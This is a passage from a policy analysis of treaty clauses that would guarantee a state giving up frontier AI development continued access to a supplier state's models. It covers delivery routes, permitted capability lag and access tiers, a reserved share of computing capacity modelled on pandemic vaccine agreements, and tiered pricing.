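*Dedicated installation in the supplier state.* The provider sets aside machines in, say, Ohio for Canadian traffic and loads a copy of the weights onto them. Other customers' demand no longer slows the hospital down. Canada can also insist that the copy stay unchanged between tests, which makes substitution easier to catch. The machines and the weights are still in the United States and subject to American law.

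With installation on the recipient's soil, the machines move to a data centre near Montreal, and the provider's staff run them there or remotely. Both governments then have some control over the service. The United States can order the company to log out and stop sending updates and spare parts. Canada can seize the machines and try to keep them running with whatever version of the model is on them.

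When weights are licensed for use in sealed hardware, the provider encrypts them and ships the file to Canada. Each time a machine starts up, its processor sends the provider's server proof that it is genuine and is running the approved software. The server then sends a key, which the processor uses inside its sealed area, where the owner cannot read it. The key expires after a set period unless the provider renews it.

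| Route | Who can switch it off | Who can copy the weights | Who can read the traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared API | The provider, at once; the supplier state, by ordering it to | The provider | The provider; the supplier state, by legal demand |
| Dedicated installation in the supplier state | The same | The provider | The same, unless encrypted processing shuts them out |
| Installation on the recipient's soil | The provider, while it has control; the recipient state, at any time | The provider; the recipient state, if it seizes the machines | The provider's operators; the recipient state |
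| Licensed weights in sealed hardware | The provider, when the key expires; the recipient state, at any time | The provider; anyone who breaks the seal | Whoever runs the machines; the provider only if the software reports back |

With sealed hardware, the key's lifespan also determines how much warning the recipient has before losing access. If keys last 90 days and the provider cannot cancel them early, a Canadian hospital that has just renewed has 90 days to find a replacement, whatever the US government decides. This protects the hospital better than a written notice period, which a supplier can ignore.

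Sealed hardware is also the least proven of the four. Cai and colleagues regard it as a promising way to prove which model is running, but it needs particular equipment and providers willing to adopt it. Shevlane expected licence keys on local machines to be less secure than control through the cloud, and noted that the developer could not directly monitor use. The approved software can refuse some requests, but nobody at the company would notice a slow attempt at misuse. A government is also about the most capable attacker a seal could face, and if it broke the seal once, it could keep the weights permanently. A supplier might reasonably limit this route to models whose theft it could tolerate.

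Canada can use different routes for different users. A shared API is good enough for students and small firms, and the routes that are harder to revoke could be kept for hospitals and ministries that cannot stop work for a week.

### Binding the companies

The treaty should oblige the supplier state to provide access. If it obliged one named company instead, Canada could lose its right when that company was sold or went bankrupt, whereas a state can turn to another provider. If there are several supplier states, the treaty should specify whether each is responsible only for access to its own companies' models or must also provide access when another supplier state fails to.

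The state then needs a way to make its companies serve recipient states. A licence is the simplest, because a licensed-development treaty needs one anyway. Companies would have to agree to this condition before getting permission for a large training run. The United States has no such licence today, and Executive Order 14409 expressly does not authorise one.

A procurement contract needs no new regulator. The US government buys a quantity of service and assigns it to Canada, preferably with a term that lets Canada enforce the contract directly. But contracts end, the company can decline to renew, and Congress has to keep paying. Dennis and colleagues suggest export finance as another option, but the US Export-Import Bank authorised less than $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023 to help countries buy American AI, which is too little to get any leading company to reserve capacity.

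Legislation reaches every provider, including those that would never sign. Its penalties must be large enough for a very rich company to notice. Christoph estimates that the EU's 3% ceiling would come to over €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. As a gentler option, EU law also lets a company under investigation offer commitments, which the Commission may then make legally binding. A supplier state could similarly invite companies to propose how they would serve recipients and then hold them to those proposals. Congress could later repeal any such law, and the hospital in Toronto would then be without its model even though the United States would be in breach of the treaty.

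### A duty to deliver or a duty to try

How much the treaty helps the hospital at that point depends on a few words. A duty to deliver makes the supplier state responsible for the result:

> The Supplier State shall ensure that users in the Recipient State can use a Qualifying Model through the route named in Annex B. If a provider stops serving those users, except under a suspension that this Agreement permits, the Supplier State shall restore service with the same or another Qualifying Model within seven days.

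A duty to make best efforts covers only its conduct:

> The Supplier State shall use its best efforts to have providers in its jurisdiction offer a Qualifying Model to users in the Recipient State, and shall report every six months on the steps it has taken.

Suppose the only American company serving Canada stops doing so because it could earn more by using its chips elsewhere. The United States would be in breach on the eighth day under the first text, but under the second it may have done enough by asking the company to reconsider. Canada would have to show that the US government could have done more, and that government would hold most of the evidence.

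A supplier has a fair reason to prefer the second text, since it can guarantee its own behaviour but not a private company's. A compromise would give the government a firm duty to do everything within its control: pass the necessary law, grant export permission, and never order a provider to cut off access except on grounds set out in the treaty. For everything else, the government would have to use its best efforts.

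Canada should be slow to accept even that, because its own promise is a duty of result. If a Canadian laboratory trains a model above the limit, Canada cannot defend itself by saying that it tried its best to prevent it. A state that gives up frontier development on those terms has a strong case for asking that the duty to supply it with the model also be a duty of result.

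## Setting access tiers and the permitted delay behind the newest models

Even under a duty of result, the United States could send Canada a model that was the best available a year earlier, or give Canadian ministries a version that refuses work the same model does for an American bank. A treaty clause therefore has to limit the capability lag, which is how far the supplied model is behind the most capable one. It also needs a rule about access tiers, the classes of users or states that get a given model with given safeguards. American officials and companies already run several kinds of tier, and none of them guarantees a foreign government a place.

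### Tiers by country

The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule, published in January 2025, put every country in one of three groups, as Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) explains. Close allies of the United States could buy advanced chips with almost no restriction, while countries under an arms embargo, including China and Russia, could buy none. In the large middle group, a company could import the equivalent of about 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips a year without a licence, and a country could import up to 50,000 between 2025 and 2027. A government that signed an agreement with Washington could double its country's cap.

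The rule also covered the weights of models trained on the largest clusters. Companies could export these weights only to organisations headquartered in the allied group, and only under strict security standards. The controls applied to hardware and files, not to API queries.

The rule put Poland, Switzerland and Israel in the middle group, and Israel and India complained. A middle-group country could negotiate for more chips, but the rule included no way to join the top group. The Carnegie Endowment recommended adding one, partly because it would give governments a reason to make Washington a good offer. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* noted that the controls did not cover published model weights, which gave middle-group states an incentive to turn to open models, and that China was the most prolific supplier of these.

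The Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, the month it was due to take effect. According to Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs*, officials promised much simpler guidance instead. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* found that both the form and the timing of the replacement were unclear. A government that had planned its data centres around its group under the rule would have had to start again after four months. A recipient state should therefore want the treaty itself to set its tier and the conditions for moving up.

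### Tiers by user

Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Fable is on general sale, with safeguards that stop ordinary users from getting help with hacking infrastructure or with sensitive biology. Mythos is for work in cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic offers it to organisations that have passed a verification programme, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

In April 2026 Anthropic judged that no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release of Mythos, and only a restricted tier of a handful of organisations could use it. Fable 5, the first version for general use, followed less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). By then Project Glasswing, the security programme through which Anthropic shared the restricted model, had about 200 partners in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net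 Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

Those foreign partners had a weaker position than the American ones. A US export control order of 12 June led Anthropic to switch off both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 returned only to some US organisations (Coleman, *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*, 2026). South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) puts the number of these organisations at more than 100.

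OpenAI briefly created a similar tier. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, and told the government who they were. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling this "bad news", since the company had planned an open launch. The public got the model on 9 July, 13 days after the partners.

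In both cases the company admits organisations one at a time, and the United States is the only government with a say. Canada's cybersecurity agency could apply for Mythos as a bank would, but its admission would not extend to a Canadian power company. A treaty could let Canada nominate organisations for the restricted tier and let the provider object to a nominee on stated grounds.

### The US government's thirty days

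Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), turned this kind of staged release into policy. It asks officials to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. A developer would give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would choose together, and then to the public. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that developers who stay out could miss out on government contracts and a place among the trusted partners.

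The 30-day period was a compromise. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14.

The order doesn't mention foreign governments. It tells officials to help provide cybersecurity tools, including these models where appropriate, to American public bodies at every level of government and to American essential services such as rural hospitals and small banks.

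Officials completed a framework in August that might have settled the matter, but the White House kept it secret. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the framework, reports that it applies only to closed models, limits and logs access during the review, and leaves unclear whether any foreign government can be a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment for Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and the United Kingdom did not reply. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) was still asking in October whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments.

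If it does, an American promise of early access could conflict with American policy from the first day, and Canada could not find out before signing. The treaty should therefore state that recipient governments qualify as trusted partners and that no unpublished rule can remove that status.

### Days, scores or parity

A treaty can define the permitted delay as a number of days, a gap in test scores, or parity with the access the supplier's own public has.

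A limit in days is the easiest to check. If the clause allows 90 days and an American company releases a model on 1 March, Canadians must have it by 30 May. But how far a 90-day delay sets the recipient back in ability depends on how fast AI is improving, which the parties can't know when they sign. If progress speeds up, the recipient can fall further behind even though the supplier meets the limit.

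A limit on the score gap instead lets the permitted delay vary with the pace of progress. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of general ability. Edwards and Emberson, in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the best open-weight models were on average 8 points behind the best closed ones in early 2026, a lag of about four months at the time. *The Epoch Brief* gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 166 in October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) and its successor, Fable 5.2, a score of 174 in November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Anthropic had released the two models 69 days apart. This is only one pair of models, but it suggests that a supplier bound to an 8-point limit might have had four months to deliver in the spring and little more than two by the autumn.

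The same two scores show a problem with setting the requirement as a percentage. Fable 5.1 has 95.4% of the newer model's score, so a clause requiring 95% would let the supplier keep delivering the older model. Because the index has no natural zero, a percentage of it means very little. A drafter who uses an index of this kind should state the gap in points.

The choice of test matters at least as much. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks to estimate how far open-weight models were behind closed ones. The gap was roughly four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the eight with private questions. A supplier that could choose the test after signing could nearly double the real lag without amending the treaty.

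Under a parity rule, Canadians get a model on the day the American public does. The parties don't need to agree on a test, and a company that wanted to delay Canadian access would have to delay its American sales too. This is the strongest of these rules for ordinary users. A definition of the owed model already needs parity between versions, and this rule extends that parity to release dates. However, it doesn't cover a model that the American public never gets. Canada's cybersecurity agency would have Fable, the public model, while its American counterpart worked with Mythos. The clause should compare ordinary Canadian users with the American public, and Canadian utilities with the American utilities that get restricted models early.

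### When the clock starts

A limit in days also needs a starting date, and companies now use important models long before they sell them, if they sell them at all. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They told the US government first, withheld their methods, and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

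Under a clause that counts 90 days from public release, Canada's 90 days would not have begun when the companies announced these findings, and would never begin if the companies never released those models. Canada's lag under the clause would be zero, since the newest model on sale would also be available in Toronto, but Canada would not have access to the model that found the weaknesses.

The date when the permitted delay starts can matter more than its length. Suppose a company starts using a model internally on 1 September, gives it to trusted partners on 1 December and puts it on sale on 1 March. A 90-day limit that starts with internal use ends on 30 November, before anyone outside the company has the model. The limit ends on 1 March if it starts with the partners' access, and on 30 May if it starts with public sale.

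Recipients will ask for the first date, when internal use began, but it is hard to enforce and suppliers have good reasons to refuse it. Only the company is sure to know that date. The US government may not, because officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. A model in its first weeks of internal use may also not have passed any safety tests, so it would not yet be a vetted model under the treaty.

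Much of the difficulty goes away if the testing deadline runs from first internal use and the delivery deadline from a later date. With 30 days for submission and 60 for the tests, the treaty body would know by day 90 that the model exists and how capable it is, even if nobody else could use it. Canada would at least learn how far behind it was, which it needs to know to judge whether its restraint is still worthwhile.

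Canada also needs the findings of such a model sooner than it needs the model, because its banks presumably rely on much of the same cryptography as American ones. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid after the United States had briefed it, so a supplier can evidently share a warning without sharing the model. A treaty could require that, if a restricted model finds a flaw in systems that recipients use, the supplier state warn them at the same time as its own agencies.

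### What a given lag is worth

The value of a promised model depends on what the recipient could get without the treaty, including any open-weight model it can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the best open-weight models on 3 December 2026 and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. The top open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind closed models.

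These gaps grow until someone publishes better weights. Kimi's gap was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. Each gap also starts at public release, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) estimates that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, is six to seven months behind the frontier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts two slightly older models four to seven months behind, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

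The treaty's model would be newer than the free one by the open-weight lag minus the permitted lag. Both lags must be measured from public release.

| Comparison | Open-weight lag | Gain if the treaty allows six months | Gain if the treaty allows one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, any open-weight model (Raschka) | About 3 months | None; the treaty model is 3 months older | 2 months |
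| General ability, American open-weight models only (Raschka) | About 6 months | None | 5 months |
| Cybersecurity (Lee and Barry) | 6–7 months | 0–1 month | 5–6 months |
| Cybersecurity (AISI) | 4–7 months | 1 month at most | 3–6 months |
| Private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8–10 months | 2–4 months | 7–9 months |

On most of these measures, access with a six-month lag would give Canada almost no capability beyond that of models it could already download. The private benchmarks are the exception, and they deserve some weight because their questions are secret. The second row would matter to a government that refused to run Chinese models in its ministries, since access with a one-month lag would then put it five months ahead of the downloadable models it was willing to use, rather than two.

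The cybersecurity rows assume that Canada gets the model without the safeguards that block hacking. For Canada's security agency, the access tier matters more than the delay. If Canada gets only the public version, a short delay is of little use to the agency, which might do more with a downloaded GLM-5.3 than with a much stronger model whose safeguards block this work.

A delay stated in months can also obscure how large the gap in ability is. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently AI models choose experiments in AI research. Each model designed experiments on eight research problems, a separate coding agent ran them, and the researchers compared the computing time used with what the best human expert on each problem had needed. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the experts' results 2.3 times as efficiently. Since December 2025, this efficiency has doubled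 about every three months.

If an ability doubles every three months, a lag of *L* months leaves the recipient behind by a factor of 2 to the power *L*/3, which is about 1.26 for one month, 2 for three months and 4 for six. A model a quarter as efficient as Opus 5.5 would need about 1.7 times as much computing time as the human experts, while Opus 5.5 needs less than half as much as they do. Before December 2025 the doubling time was 14 months, so a six-month lag would have meant a factor of only 1.35. If a clause had fixed the delay at six months then, the factor would since have become about three times as large.

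But the factor of four is uncertain. The 95% interval for the doubling time is 1.7 to 5 months, so the six-month factor could be anything from 2.3 to 11.5. The quality of the models' final results has improved far more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months, so on that measure a six-month lag corresponds to a factor of only 1.33. The test also concerns AI research, which a state under restraint has largely agreed to give up. A Canadian hospital that wants accurate summaries of patients' notes might hardly notice the difference. The lag would matter more to the supplier, whose companies could use the newer model to build the next one.

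### The case for a delay, and the recipient's reply

Suppliers have a serious security reason to want some delay. A model that is good at finding software flaws helps whoever has it first, and defenders need time to find the flaws, write fixes and install them. The danger continues after a fix is published, because an attacker can study the fix to work out the flaw it repairs. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) had GLM-5.3 do this with Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users, and it produced working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each.

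A company may also need the time to build safeguards, as Anthropic did in the months between the first Mythos and Fable 5.

These reasons expire once an open-weight model has the same hacking ability, because holding back the closed model then protects nobody. On current figures, open-weight models take six or seven months to catch up. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argues that they more or less have already. That seems too strong, since half a year is long enough to repair a lot of software. But a supplier that asks for a longer delay must be relying on some other reason, such as its companies' commercial lead, and the recipient can bargain over that openly.

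Canada's best reply is that it has defenders too, and its hospitals run the same browsers and operating systems as American ones. If American utilities get the strongest model a month before Canadian utilities, an attacker who learns of a flaw in that month will find the Canadian systems easier to enter. "Defence first" is a good argument for giving essential services access before the general public, but not for giving one party's essential services access before another's. Early access for foreign defenders is practical, since Anthropic's programme had partners in more than 15 countries before the June order.

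Canada should also watch how separate delays add up, even when each looks reasonable. Suppose the US government takes its 30 days and trusted partners then have the model for 13 days, as they did with GPT-5.6. The treaty's testers begin a 60-day review on the day of public release, and the clause allows a further 30 days after that. The Canadian hospital gets the model 133 days after the US government did and 90 days after the American public, or about when an equally capable one would be free to download. The clause should set a single limit on the total delay, and testing should start before release so that it overlaps with the other periods.

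A text that does most of this could be short:

> Users in the Recipient State shall have access to a Qualifying Model on the day the provider offers it to the public in the Supplier State. Operators of essential services whom the Recipient State nominates shall have access to any earlier or less restricted version on the same day, and on the same terms, as comparable operators in the Supplier State. The Supplier State may postpone either date once, for no more than 30 days in total, if it gives the treaty body written reasons related to security.

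The 30-day delay matches what the US government allows itself under its own order. The United States would probably ask for 90 days, the figure in the May draft. Canada should resist, because a 90-day delay would again leave the supplied model hardly any newer than the free one.

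## Guaranteeing a share of capacity, with terms taken from vaccine agreements

A Canadian hospital could have the right to buy access to the newest model on the day it goes on sale and still be unable to use it because the provider has no free chips to run it. When chips are scarce, the provider decides whose requests to serve first, and it has strong reasons to favour its largest customers and its own government.

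Computing capacity can run short, as vaccines did, because demand can grow much faster than supply. A popular new model can multiply requests within days, while even the fastest planned frontier data centre takes about a year to build, on Finke's figures. Until it opens, providers have to ration their existing chips by raising prices, slowing replies, capping each customer's use or turning customers away. A company may also move chips from inference to training its next model.

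### COVAX had contracts but no place in the queue

COVAX, launched in April 2020, was an international pool for buying COVID-19 vaccines. Richer members paid for their own doses, and donors paid for those of 92 lower-income economies. In early 2021, according to *Public health round-up*, COVAX was on track to deliver at least 2 billion doses by the end of the year.

*The Race for Global Equitable Access to COVID-19 Vaccines* reports that COVAX had expected to deliver up to 100 million doses by the end of March 2021 but delivered 38 million. By the end of the year it had delivered 957 million, less than half of what it had planned, according to *COVAX and COVID‐19 Vaccine Inequity*.

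By September 2021, COVAX had legally binding commitments for up to 4.5 billion doses but had delivered only 240 million, or about 5% of that, according to UNICEF's *Joint COVAX statement on supply forecast for 2021 and early 2022* (2021). Gavi (2022), the vaccine alliance that managed COVAX's purchases, explains that the pool had no money at the start and approached manufacturers months after rich countries did, so the manufacturers filled those countries' orders first.

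Export bans made this worse. According to *Outlook of pandemic preparedness in a post-COVID-19 world*, nearly three-quarters of COVAX's initial supply came from one Indian manufacturer. When India banned vaccine exports during its wave of infections in March 2021, COVAX was left 90 million doses short. Gavi's *COVAX* attributes a 25% drop in the forecast since June partly to problems in expanding production, which a better contract would not have fixed.

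COVAX eventually delivered almost 2 billion doses, according to *Lessons from COVAX* (2026) by Itad, its outside evaluator, but they arrived late. *Equity and Pandemic Influenza Vaccine Response* (Rawlings, Kim and Huvos, 2026) reports that a year after vaccines became available, only 4% of people in low-income countries were fully vaccinated, while high-income countries had received enough doses for 70%. Gavi recommends that in future poorer countries get their doses at the same time as rich ones. An access clause needs the same rule for computing capacity.

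### How the influenza contracts work

A similar claim already exists for influenza. The World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization (WHO), adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework in 2011, after poorer countries had waited for vaccine in the 2009 pandemic.

The exchange begins when a country finds an influenza virus that could cause a pandemic and shares samples with a network of laboratories that WHO coordinates. Companies want those samples to make vaccines. Any company that receives one from the network must sign a contract with WHO, the Standard Material Transfer Agreement 2 (SMTA2). WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts* explains that each shipment includes a notice of this duty, and that a public online system records where the samples go.

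*A roadmap to equity in pandemic preparedness, prevention and response* notes that the Framework is soft law. The contracts, however, bind the companies that sign them. An AI treaty would have the opposite problem because it would bind the supplier state but not the company.

WHO's model contract has a vaccine or antiviral manufacturer choose at least two of six commitments:

- donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine to WHO as it produces it
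- reserve at least 10% for WHO at affordable prices
- donate an agreed number of courses of antiviral medicine
- reserve such courses at affordable prices
- license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries at fair royalties
- grant such licences free of royalties.

A footnote lets the two vaccine percentages range from 5% to 20%. A company that makes both vaccines and antivirals could choose the antiviral and licence options and promise no vaccine. A drafter who copies this list of options for AI should make the capacity share compulsory, because otherwise providers will offer training courses instead.

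Rawlings and colleagues, who work at WHO, count 17 contracts between WHO and manufacturers that would together make about 87% of the world's pandemic influenza vaccine. The contracts commit about 11% of expected world production, or an average of nearly 13% of the signatories' own output. In the best case, WHO would receive about 940 million doses in the first 12 months of production. WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* gives a total of more than 100 SMTA2s, but that includes contracts with universities and research institutes, which have no vaccine to give.

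Two features of these contracts suit AI well. The commitment is a percentage, so it grows if production grows. It also applies in real time. A company that has pledged 10% must hand over 10 of every 100 doses as it makes them, and can't serve its other customers first and WHO at the end of the year.

No manufacturer has yet had to deliver under the Framework, because there has been no influenza pandemic since 2009. The claim that it would produce a fairer response than the one to COVID-19 is therefore still a prediction by people who help to run it. Rawlings and colleagues acknowledge that the contracts are subject to national export rules, so a government that copied India's ban could stop the shipments. The model text also leaves the parties to agree on the contract's duration, its termination and the events that excuse non-delivery, and whether Canada got its capacity during a shortage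 would depend on these terms.

### The Pandemic Agreement and its unfinished annex

Article 12 of the *WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2025) would extend the idea to other pathogens and raise the share. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of its real-time production of vaccines, treatments and tests. It would donate at least 10% of its production and reserve the rest of the 20% at affordable prices. A company making 100 million doses a month would give WHO 10 million free and reserve about 10 million more for sale. The minimum donation is firm, but the agreement allows "flexibility" in the reserved part for each manufacturer's nature and capacity. WHO would distribute the products according to public health risk and need.

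None of this is in force. The Assembly adopted the agreement on 20 May 2025, but states can't sign it until the Assembly also adopts an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS), which is to contain the working terms. Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline and got another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes the rival models that the Africa Group and the European Union presented in July. Both include binding contracts but differ on when a company's duty to share benefits would arise. States also disagree about whether the annex should contain complete standard contracts or only minimum terms, leaving WHO to negotiate the rest with each company.

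Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) reports that the September round ended without consensus even on the definition of a pathogen with pandemic potential. In November, governments repeated their aim to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

An AI treaty could stall in the same way. The parties might agree on 10% of capacity in a week and then spend two years negotiating the contract, even though Canada had already closed its frontier programme. Article 12 guards against this by requiring all elements of the PABS system to come into operation at the same time. An access clause could do the same by having the recipient's restraint begin on the day the providers' contracts take effect.

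Canada could also use an argument from the annex talks almost unchanged. South Centre's *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System* (2026) objects to any text that would oblige states to share samples but let companies choose whether to share benefits. A treaty would have the same imbalance if it bound Canada to restraint but let American providers choose whether to provide access.

The agreement offers little protection against export bans. Its parties would recognise the importance of keeping emergency trade measures targeted, proportionate, transparent and temporary, but India could have described its own ban that way. The American export order that led Anthropic to switch off two models in June 2026 shows that the risk extends to AI. An access clause should exempt the reserved share from all export restrictions except suspensions that the treaty itself allows.

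### A share of what, and when

A vaccine contract can count doses, but computing capacity has no equally obvious unit. The choice of unit affects how easily a supplier can technically meet its obligation while leaving a hospital waiting for access.

Accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models, are the easiest thing to inspect. But a provider could assign its oldest ones to Canada, so the treaty should count them in equivalents of a reference chip, as MIRI's agreement does with the H100.

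Tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes, are closer to what a hospital uses. But a small model needs far less computing power to produce each token than a large one does, so a quota of a billion tokens a day would have to specify the model. The quota would also lose value if newer models needed more tokens for each task.

Either unit fails if the treaty measures it over too long a period. Suppose the provider owes recipients 10% of each day's capacity. It could give them nothing during the four busiest hours and 12% during the other twenty, which averages 10%. The hospital would then have no service all afternoon, despite having plenty overnight. The nearest equivalent to "real-time production" is an hourly share of the chips running the owed models, including at peak hours.

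The clause should also protect the total from which the percentage is calculated. If a provider with a million inference chips moved 300,000 of them to training, a 10% share would fall from 100,000 chips to 70,000 without any breach. The provider could also reduce the total by reserving its best model for its own researchers and not counting that use. The clause should count internal use and set a floor, either as a number of chips or as a percentage of all the capacity the provider operates.

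The Pandemic Agreement's share would apply once WHO had determined, under its procedures, that there was a pandemic emergency. A shortage of computing capacity could end before a treaty body could meet, so priority should start automatically when the provider begins to refuse or delay requests. Canadian hospitals can record how long their own requests take, which gives Canada some evidence that doesn't come from the provider.

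When there is no shortage, the provider could rent the reserved chips to anyone, as long as it returned them within minutes when needed. This makes a reserve of computing capacity much cheaper to keep than a reserve of vaccine, because a dose cannot be recovered once it has been injected.

### An illustration with a million chips

In an example with invented figures, a provider runs one million inference chips and owes 10% of them, or 100,000, to three recipients: Canada (40 million people), State B (60 million) and State C (100 million). At the daily peak, hospitals and other essential services need 30,000 chips in Canada, 30,000 in State B and 20,000 in State C. State C has the most people but needs the fewest chips because few of its hospitals use the model yet. Including less urgent uses, the three states would use all 100,000.

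Other customers want 1,150,000 chips at the peak, so total demand is 1,250,000 and the provider can meet only 80% of it. If it serves its other customers first, the recipients get nothing. If it cuts everyone equally, they get 80,000 chips. If the recipients have priority, they get their full 100,000, and the provider meets about 78% of other customers' demand instead of the 80% it would meet under equal cuts. Priority at this size therefore places little burden on the provider, and it gives the recipients full service instead of none if the provider would otherwise serve its other customers first.

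The recipients still have to divide the chips. The table compares dividing them by population with covering essential services first and then dividing any that remain by population.

| | Canada | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential need at peak | 30,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| By population, with priority | 20,000 | 30,000 | 50,000 |
| By population, everyone cut equally | 16,000 | 24,000 | 40,000 |
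| By need, with priority | 34,000 | 36,000 | 30,000 |
| By need, everyone cut equally | 30,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 |

If chips are divided by population, Canada's essential services are 10,000 chips short even with priority, while State C has 30,000 more than its essential services can use. Dividing by need covers every hospital in both cases. For Canada, the formula matters more than whether essential services get priority or everyone's access is cut equally, although neither helps if the provider can serve its home customers first.

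Need is harder to measure than population because every ministry will claim to be essential, and a formula based on past use favours countries that adopted the model early. Sharing the remainder by population gives State C some room to catch up. Subtracting the chips a state already owns from its share would penalise it for keeping a reserve against a cut-off. The PIP Framework leaves the detailed criteria until the start of a pandemic, when WHO will know more about the virus. AI recipients should agree the criteria in advance, since they would otherwise be negotiating over chips during the shortage.

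The number of recipients matters more than any of this. If states with a combined population of 6 billion shared the same 100,000 chips in proportion to population, Canada would get about 670, or 2% of what its essential services need. Vaccine agreements can accept a wide membership because their purpose is to reach everyone at risk. An access clause is meant to compensate states for restraint, so a state that closes a real frontier programme could reasonably insist on a guaranteed minimum of its own. The treaty would have to count only programmes that existed before negotiations began, or it would reward governments for starting programmes just to give them up.

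A drafter could put the main terms in a few sentences:

> The Supplier State shall ensure that, in every hour, each Provider keeps available to the Recipient States at least 10% of the computing capacity on which it runs Qualifying Models for any user, including itself. When demand exceeds capacity, the Provider shall serve requests within this share first. The Supplier State shall not restrict the export of this share, except under a suspension that this Agreement permits.

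An annex would set the floor, the division among recipients and the price, which need not be the same for all of them.

### Where the comparison with vaccines fails

WHO can get a manufacturer to sign because it controls virus samples the manufacturer wants. Canada's restraint gives it no similar leverage over an American AI company, which can train and sell its next model whether or not Canada is building one and may even benefit from having one fewer competitor. The benefit of restraint goes mainly to the supplier state, so that state has to impose the duty to provide capacity on its companies.

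Even with viruses, this kind of leverage may be weaker than it looks. *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (Love, 2026) argues that companies can often get pathogens elsewhere, and that proving which sample went into which product may be impractical. It proposes attaching the duty to the authorisation and sale of the finished product, where governments have reliable leverage over manufacturers. This approach transfers well to AI, because the supplier state can make the reserved share a condition of a licence to train or sell a model, without having to trace what went into it.

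A provider can also divert capacity faster than a government can divert vaccine. The government has to stop a shipment, and the buyer sees that it hasn't arrived. The provider can reassign chips in minutes by changing a setting, perhaps for a single afternoon, and the hospital may notice only that the model is slow. Continuous measurement therefore matters more for capacity than for doses. The provider can restore the service just as quickly, so a short deadline for repair is reasonable.

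Canada also can't stockpile chip time as it can vaccine doses. No one can stockpile a vaccine against a virus that hasn't appeared yet, as *PIPDeploy* points out, but once production begins, doses that arrive in March are still in the freezer if an export ban follows in April. Chip time that Canada doesn't use in March is lost. A reserved share can protect the hospital when the provider is busy, but if the United States ends the service altogether, Canada has only what it keeps on its own soil.

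## Setting the price, with lessons from tiered pricing of medicines

Canada can pay what American customers pay and mainly needs protection against later increases. A poorer recipient may need a discount, because a reserved share of capacity does little for a hospital that can't afford to use it. Drug companies have charged poor countries less than rich ones for decades, so a drafter can look at which of those discounts lasted and which countries they left out.

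### When a seller can charge two prices

*A win-win solution* (Moon, Jambert and colleagues, 2011) defines tiered pricing as systematically charging more for the same product in richer markets than in poorer ones. Tiered pricing needs buyers who differ in what they can pay and a seller with some control over the price, usually because a patent keeps competitors out. Something must also stop buyers in the low-price market from reselling in the high-price one.

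Under those conditions, a low tier can raise the seller's profit by bringing in customers who would otherwise buy nothing. But a large discount can still leave the price far above cost. According to *Profits First, Health Second*, Gilead charged $84,000 for a course of its hepatitis C drug in the United States and $900 in Egypt, India and Pakistan, while generic manufacturers could have sold it profitably for $150 to $300.

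### HIV medicines: prices fell when competitors arrived

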